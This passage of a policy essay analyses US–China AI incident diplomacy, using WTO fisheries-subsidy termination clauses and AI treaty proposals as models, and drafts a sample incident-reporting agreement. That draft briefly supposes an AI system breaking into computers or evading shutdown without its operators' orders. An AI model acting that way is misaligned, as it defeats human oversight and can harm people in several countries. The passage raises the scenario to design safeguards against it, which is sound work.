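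A government that breaks a promise can more easily deny having made it if only the other side has described it in public. Xi's remark in Shenzhen is consistent with Bessent's account, but Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, and speakers at the UN had made similar appeals the day before. The phrase "human control" was so common that its appearance in both agreements is weak evidence that one led to the other.

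Compliance would also do little to build trust. Outsiders can't tell from a missile strike whether a person approved it, and a military can change its software after an inspection. Presumably neither side wants a machine to start a war on its own, so for the most dangerous decisions, both have promised to do what they would have done anyway. Keeping that promise would not show either side that the other is trustworthy.

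The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader than the Lima statement but probably not deeper. The militaries could deepen it by using their planned crisis-communications memorandum to agree on which systems need human approval and how long a person must have to decide.

### What a warning line could contribute to a verified limit

The incident channel may have more practical value than the military understanding, because officials have to build something to operate it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that it would need named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He thought its advantage was that it required only a recognition that both countries were vulnerable, not strategic trust. A binding accord could reuse some of what the channel and the dialogue produce.

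| What a verified limit would need | Could the channel or dialogue help? |
|---|---|
| Officials who can reach each other quickly | Yes, if both sides name them and answer |
| Shared definitions of dangerous events and capabilities | Partly, if they classify incidents together |
| Comparable tests of advanced models | Yes, if the planned exchange of methods happens |
| Developers that report to their governments | Only if each government requires it at home |
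| A count of advanced chips and where they are | No, because chips are outside the talks |
| Inspectors with access to data centers | No |

The last two rows are the most important for a limit on training compute. To enforce the November restrictions, American officials have to find out who rents computing power and from which data centers. Verifying a limit would require close to the same information. But the officials are collecting it to keep chips from China, and China has no reason to help. By leaving chips out of the channel, the two governments excluded the part of AI policy from which they could learn the most about verification.

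A government also learns less about a partner from a voluntary warning system than from an inspection. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be candid and report every serious incident, or secretive and report none. If serious incidents occur in half of all years, a year of silence lowers the chance that the partner is candid from 50% to 33%. If they occur in one year out of ten, the chance falls only to 47%, so silence is nearly uninformative when incidents are rare. A single report of a real and embarrassing accident would be much more informative, because in this example a secretive government would never send it.

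At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different sequence. Governments would first make small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with a bilateral version of the last step. It is the easiest for them because it restricts nobody, but it postpones work on verification, which has delayed other arms agreements.

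Most specialists quoted in autumn 2026 supported the channel but expected little from it at first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built", and that later meetings could take up distillation and AI weapons. In November he applied the same reasoning to trade. The two sides might start with farm goods, he told Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, because these were easier than AI or chips. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, saw the focus on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also urged the two governments to make a habit of talking.

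Harjani was more skeptical. He called the channel an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but doubted that the two sides would use it effectively and said it would do little to reduce competition. Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. These views are compatible because a channel can be useful in a crisis without leading the two countries to slow down.

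The model Godek and Elmgren recommend for a standing AI dialogue, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, supports this more modest expectation. The American and Chinese militaries have discussed safety at sea under the agreement since 1998. China cancelled its meetings in 2022 after a dispute over Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. The agreement has lasted, but it has not led to limits on either navy.

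### What to watch for in 2027

The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, which could test whether the AI dialogue can survive worse relations. If the truce lapses or the United States tightens chip controls again, and officials still meet about AI, the dialogue does not depend entirely on good relations. If China cancels a session because of chips, leaving them off the agenda will not have protected the dialogue.

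The strongest evidence for the momentum reading would be a government sending a warning that embarrassed it, followed by a more detailed exchange about what went wrong. A joint test of a model, or even an agreed way to run one, would also support it, since negotiators could use it in a binding accord. Support from the military side would require China to state the Shenzhen understanding in its own words, or both governments to define a "major" action.

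The first deal would look more like an obstacle if American officials cited the channel as a reason to refuse stronger rules, or if members of Congress who had wanted a binding agreement stopped asking for one. The most worrying outcome on chips would be a deal that relaxed the controls in return for rare earths or purchases of farm goods, with nothing on AI safety. If the United States instead offered to relax them in return for inspections of Chinese data centers, leaving the controls out in 2026 would only have postponed that exchange.

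If the channel stays open but unused and neither government asks the other for more, it was probably the only deal available. That conclusion would need revisiting if either government proposed a binding limit, because the other's reply would show whether it was willing to bargain and whether it wanted chips, inspections or something else in return.

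## Treaty clauses that keep a first step from being the last

When the United States and China announced their incident channel, they set no date or condition for anything deeper. Governments can instead write the follow-up into the first agreement. WTO members did this in their 2022 treaty on fishing subsidies, which will end automatically unless they complete it.

### What the fisheries agreement banned and left out

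Governments give their fishing industries an estimated $35 billion a year. Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) cites a 2019 study that classed more than $22 billion of such support as harmful because it pays for boats and fuel that let fleets catch too much. WTO members had been negotiating over these subsidies since 2001. By 2022 they were so divided that ministers split the issue in two and adopted the easier part.

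That part, known in Geneva as "Fish 1", bans subsidies for vessels caught fishing illegally, for fishing overfished stocks (unless the aim is to rebuild them), and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Each ban is narrow. The *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2023) does not require any government to investigate illegal fishing, and a stock counts as overfished only if the coastal state or a regional body recognises it as such. The unmanaged high seas account for a very small share of the world's fishing, according to the South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025).

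Ministers left out most of the harmful subsidies, including support for fuel, shipbuilding and modernisation. To reach consensus, they removed a draft article on subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing. They told negotiators to keep working on it in a second stage, "Fish 2".

The agreement entered into force on September 15, 2025, when two thirds of WTO members had accepted it. Under Article 12, if members have not adopted "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of that date, the agreement "shall stand immediately terminated", unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. The South Centre gives the last day as September 14, 2029, and Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) gives September 15.

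Members only have to adopt the second-stage rules by then and can ratify them later. The required standard may also be lower than it looks, because ministers had originally asked for "comprehensive and effective" rules and Article 12 leaves out "effective". A weak text that covered every kind of subsidy might be enough to save the agreement.

### The second stage after Yaoundé

The clause has not produced a second agreement so far. In Yaoundé in March 2026, ministers agreed to continue the talks and aim to present recommendations at their next conference in 2028. Kristen Hopewell, a trade policy specialist at the University of British Columbia, told Mongabay that this was "just kicking the can down the road another two years." CFFA's *To subsidise or not to subsidise, that is not the question* is more optimistic, citing added political momentum to finish before the first agreement expires.

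Later events support Hopewell. The new chair, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, scheduled three weeks of discussion for autumn 2026, mainly to gather ideas, and negotiations are due to restart in 2027. Trade β Blog reports that he expects subsidies for distant-water fleets, which fish far from home, to take up much of that year. In earlier drafts, members could not agree whether a country should count as a major distant-water fisher at 2% of the world's catch or at 4%.

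Three governments oppose the current draft, and the clause threatens each of them differently.

| Government | First agreement | Objection to the second-stage draft | What it would lose if the first agreement ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepted | Preferential treatment for developing countries | Limits on other countries' subsidies, though it shows little interest in the talks |
| India | Accepted in July 2026 | Wants a 25-year transition and limits based on subsidy per fisher | Some protection from illegal foreign fleets, and credit for joining |
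| Indonesia | Not accepted | Says the draft infringes its rights under the law of the sea | Other countries' restraint, but no obligations or status of its own |

The United States used to support the draft, and at the end of 2024 the chair counted only India and Indonesia as opponents. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would no longer consider the text even as a basis for talks, and SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* reports that its position has hardened. Because of the delay, the second stage has already lost one important supporter.

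India is the closest example of a government that wants only the first step. In Governance Now's *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2* (2026), M. Krishnan and Badri Narayanan Gopalakrishnan argue that accepting the first agreement silenced critics who called India an obstructionist, helped its seafood exports and left it with "full leverage" over the second. The first agreement also requires little of India, since it does not touch general support for fuel, ice or gear, and developing countries are exempt from challenges to most subsidies in their own waters until September 2027. If the clause takes effect, India will have been fully bound for two years.

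### Would members really let it die?

As the SALT I freeze showed, an end date puts no pressure on governments that expect to keep the first deal anyway. Suppose a country gains 4 from the first agreement and would lose 3 from the second. It will refuse the second unless a clause would end the first in response, and it thinks the chance of that termination is above 75%. If it expects the others to save the first agreement at the last minute, it will still refuse.

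At a General Council meeting in July 2025, one government proposed that the first agreement's survival no longer depend on the second. The South Centre reports that many others saw this as a question for 2028 or later. *DG's move to bring "Fish 1" into force in September sparks concerns* (Kanth, 2025) describes fears among developing countries that the WTO's director-general and several South American governments wanted the same change. The article relies on unnamed envoys, so it is weak evidence of the director-general's intentions. But it does show that governments were unsure whether the first agreement would really lapse, even before it had entered into force.

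The consensus rule makes the threat more believable than the one in SALT I. The General Council could save the agreement only by consensus, so any one member could block the rescue. But the second-stage rules also need consensus, so the agreement could end even if nearly every government wanted to keep it in some form.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much the first agreement is worth compared with the second. Suppose that after 2029 the first would be worth 2 to all members together and the second another 10. Without the clause, members have a 10% chance of agreeing on the second. The clause raises this to 25%, but if they fail, there is an even chance that they also lose the first. On average, the clause then adds 1.5 (an extra 15% chance of gaining 10) and loses 0.75 (a 37.5% chance of losing 2). If the first agreement were worth 5, the average loss would be about 1.9,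 and the clause would do more harm than good.

The first agreement is also becoming more valuable as governments use it. In October 2026, members examined governments' reports under it for the first time, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). Termination would end that process and the small fund that helps poorer members comply. Xuefei Shi, a researcher quoted by SeafoodSource, thinks termination would strengthen the large distant-water fleets and that small-scale fishers in India and Indonesia would lose the most. If so, the Indian and Indonesian governments, which say they are protecting those fishers, have more to lose than their bargaining suggests.

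The clause may also weaken the second agreement. Members that want strict rules generally value the first agreement most, so as 2029 approaches they will be tempted to accept almost any text that keeps it in force. Serdy (2023), in *The 2022 Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, calls the omission of the wider rules a triumph for members that wanted a limited agreement, but adds that the clause could still vindicate the other side. That vindication would be worth little, because it would leave both sides without any rules.

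A clause like this would be a bad fit for an AI incident channel. Warnings are useful whether or not a larger accord follows, and a government that opposed the accord might be glad to see the obligation to send them expire. The deadline would also come far too late. The fisheries deadline falls more than seven years after ministers adopted the agreement, because it is counted from the date the agreement entered into force. If a second AI agreement lost 30% of its value with each year of delay, as in the earlier example, only about 8% of that value would be left after seven years.

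### Dates, votes and thresholds

Negotiators have gentler ways to make a first agreement lead to further ones. The simplest is a clause that requires more negotiations and sets a date for them, which keeps governments from forgetting the remaining issues when their attention moves elsewhere. The WTO's farm talks began in 2000 because the Uruguay Round agreement required it, and ASEAN and China missed their deadline for a goods agreement by only five months.

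But governments can attend every meeting and concede nothing. Under the 2022 fisheries decision, negotiators were to make recommendations to the next ministerial conference, in Abu Dhabi in 2024. Ministers instead received a chair's draft with the main provisions on overfishing still in brackets, which usually mark disagreement. Governments also promised a permanent solution on food stocks and did not deliver it. Agreeing to a deadline is easy, but each missed deadline makes the next promise less believable. Deadlines work best when governments have already decided to finish and need only a timetable.

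Tightening a treaty by vote addresses a different problem, that each further step gives every member a new chance to object. The Montreal Protocol solved this problem for chemicals already on its list. The fisheries agreement has only a review, due by 2030, after which a committee may propose amendments but cannot impose them. The agreement may end a year before that deadline.

Voting requires governments to accept in advance that others may outvote them, which powerful states rarely do on security. It also makes little sense between two parties, since either both must agree or one can bind the other. The United States and China could instead fix a schedule at the start. They might promise to warn each other within 72 hours in the first year and within 24 hours from the second, with either government needing the other's consent to keep the 72-hour limit. But they would have to choose the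 schedule before they knew from experience whether it worked.

Conditional entry into force protects governments that are willing to act only if enough others do. It worked for the Information Technology Agreement, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. Requiring every state on a long list to ratify is risky even when each is likely to do so. If 44 states each have an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them will is only 41%.

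The WTO fisheries agreement could enter into force once any two thirds of members had ratified it. Within days of its adoption, Kanth (2022) warned in *WTO Fisheries Subsidies Agreement may take time for ratification* that reaching that number might take several years, and it took more than three. Because no single country could delay it, the agreement entered into force without India or Indonesia. As of November 2026, 42 members with almost a fifth of the world's sea catch had still not joined, according to Trade β Blog. An AI agreement that did not need the United States or China to ratify it would enter into force sooner but might leave most of the danger unregulated.

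### Giving governments a reason to take the next step

Holding back part of a concession makes the second step more attractive to a government that would lose from it, because the government gets the rest only when it agrees to go further. None of the devices above does this. Holding back also protects against the loss of leverage, as the instalment does in the two-issue example. India's refusal in 2014 shows that this can work, but the tariffs the United States kept after Phase One were not enough to win a second phase.

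This works only if the benefit can be divided, the other side wants it, and the holder can go without whatever it gains from sharing. The fisheries agreement does not meet these conditions because a country that accepts it gets all of its benefits at once, which leaves nothing to reward a government for accepting the second stage. The fund might have provided that reward, but donors had pledged only 11.5 million Swiss francs by June 2025.

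Open accession helps when a first agreement has too few members. Ten months after the fisheries agreement entered into force, India could accept it without negotiating terms. The procurement agreement, which makes newcomers bargain with the existing parties, has stayed small. Easy entry has a drawback if each newcomer can block later changes, and a reluctant government may even join to block them. Negotiators can avoid this by letting any state accept the existing duties but only some members decide on new ones.

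Measures against outsiders are meant to stop countries from gaining by staying out. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans are the best precedent, but the fisheries talks are a less encouraging one. In a July 2025 trade deal, the United States required Indonesia to "accept and fully implement" the fisheries agreement, according to Kanth. Indonesia had still not accepted it 16 months later. A single line in a large trade deal puts little pressure on a country, especially if the country applying the pressure has lost interest in the subject. Such measures can also provoke retaliation, and they give outsiders a reason to call the agreement a way of holding them back, a concern Pakistan has already raised about AI.

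### How proposals for AI treaties order their steps

Most proposals for an AI treaty use some of these devices, although they disagree about where to begin. The most demanding comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence until developers can make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

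The United States and China would lead the coalition and make up its first executive council. Other states could join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and those that refused could face sanctions and export controls. The council could change the thresholds later, and Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in those decisions so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

They also propose a staged path from present conditions to the full agreement, but their estimates leave little time for it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So even without a termination clause, a bilateral limit would eventually stop working unless other countries joined or were kept from catching up. They also warn that monitoring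 becomes harder as chips spread. These are good reasons to start tracking chips at an early stage, but the US–China channel leaves chips out altogether.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes three steps, starting with domestic regulation. Governments would first require companies to report large training runs and later to get approval for them. An international agency, growing out of the network of AI safety institutes and the summits, would then certify national rules. Finally, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This import ban could be powerful because many stages of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear export control list has at least six manufacturers.

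Belfield expects each structure to create "internal incentives and pressures" for the next, which is the momentum argument. Events since 2024 count against it. President Trump revoked the executive order that required American companies to report large training runs, and the summits moved away from safety. The chip controls survived, but the United States uses them to slow China down and has not offered access in return for safety rules. Belfield's plan offers a strong reward at the end but does very little to protect the early steps from a change of government.

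The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues outline puts both steps in one agreement, with audits first and a pause only if they reveal unacceptable risks. This could bring in governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose one of them sees a 10% chance of such a finding and thinks it would lose 20 units of value from a pause. Its expected loss from signing is 2, so it will sign if binding its rivals is worth 3. If the audits do find unacceptable risks, however, it faces the full loss of 20. It may want the pause anyway if it accepts the evidence, but it will try to withdraw if it doesn't.

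*Beyond a piecemeal approach* proposes a framework convention, which would not need governments to agree on such a trigger in advance because it would leave difficult obligations to later protocols. But each protocol would bind only the governments that consented to it, so a government could accept the convention and none of the protocols. The convention could discourage this by reserving some benefit for governments that accept the protocols.

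How easily governments can leave also affects whether they sign. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only set out how a single state may withdraw. He recommends limiting training compute for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would work out when the limit could safely rise.

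A fixed period is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race ahead. A government could do the same before a fisheries-style deadline. Finke would also allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data center. This is meant to let members respond if an outsider begins to catch up, but it would also give a government that disliked an audit's findings a quick way out of a pause. A conditional treaty might therefore need a longer notice period.

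Finke's question arises once a government has agreed to a serious limit. None of these proposals fully explains what would persuade a government that is satisfied with less to go further.

### A sample agreement on AI incidents

An incident-reporting agreement is a more modest way to try these clauses. The version below includes a duty to negotiate by a set date, a benefit that members withhold, and open accession.

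1. Each member names an office that answers at all hours. It warns the other members within 24 hours of learning of a serious AI incident, and tells them whatever they need to protect themselves.
2. An incident is serious if an AI system breaks into computers or evades shutdown without orders from its operators, if someone steals a frontier model, or if another government could mistake what an AI system did for an attack by a state.
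3. Each member requires its frontier developers to report such incidents to the office within 12 hours.
4. Talks on inspections after serious incidents begin within three months. Negotiators publish a text within a year, with any disputed points marked. Members that agree on a text may adopt it among themselves.
5. Members that accept inspections share a library of full technical reports, testing methods and safeguards that have worked. They may open it to another member only if all of them consent.
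6. Any state may join by accepting points 1 to 3.
7. The duty to warn has no end date, whether or not the talks on inspections succeed.

Under point 2, the United States would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack had no Chinese victim. Point 4 prevents a member that dislikes inspections from blocking them for everyone. Point 5 uses the consensus rule that makes the fisheries threat believable, but applies it to something members can do without for a while.

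### Testing it on a government that wants only warnings

Suppose government B wants only warnings. Receiving them is worth 4 to it, and the library would be worth another 3. The table compares the sample agreement with two alternatives. One gives B the warnings and the library at once, with no conditions. The other also gives B both at once, but ends everything if B has not accepted inspections by a deadline.

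| Cost of inspections to B | No conditions | Sample agreement | Everything ends without inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Refuses, keeps 7 | Accepts, gets 5 | Accepts, gets 5 |
| 5 | Refuses, keeps 7 | Refuses, keeps 4 | Accepts, gets 2 |
| 8 | Refuses, keeps 7 | Refuses, keeps 4 | Refuses, gets 0 |

The sample agreement persuades B only if the cost of inspections is low, but the warnings continue whether or not B agrees. The termination clause also persuades B when inspections cost 5, as long as B believes the threat to end the agreement. If B sees more than a 29% chance that the others will give in and keep the agreement going, it refuses at that cost. When inspections cost 8, the clause ends the warnings without persuading B.

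Open accession can improve the result over time. If each new state that accepts inspections adds 0.5 to the value of the library, B will accept inspections, which place a burden of 5 on it, once five more states have joined. This is Baldwin's domino effect. It depends on the new states having incidents and methods worth reading about, and small countries without frontier developers might add almost nothing.

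The main weakness is that the other members may lose patience. If the United States wanted inspections and China did not, American officials would still want to learn about Chinese testing methods, and might offer to open the library without inspections. If the United States were the only member that had accepted inspections, no other member could stop it. Allies that had also accepted them could refuse consent, so it would help if several joined early.

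The library may also be the wrong thing to hold back. China has asked for chips, not testing methods, and if the library is worth only 1 to Beijing, Beijing will refuse even inspections with a burden of 2. A chip license for a monitored data center would be a stronger inducement, but it would make the agreement depend on chip policy, which the two governments have kept out of their talks. The library might work better if the United States were the reluctant party, because American officials already want information about threats from Chinese laboratories.

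No version of point 5 helps with a member that receives every warning and sends none. Other members would learn of this only when an incident came to light through a victim, a journalist or their own intelligence services. They could then stop warning that member, but this would make them less safe too, because an AI system out of control in one country can do damage in others. Inspections would help find concealed incidents, but a government that conceals them has the strongest reason to refuse inspections.
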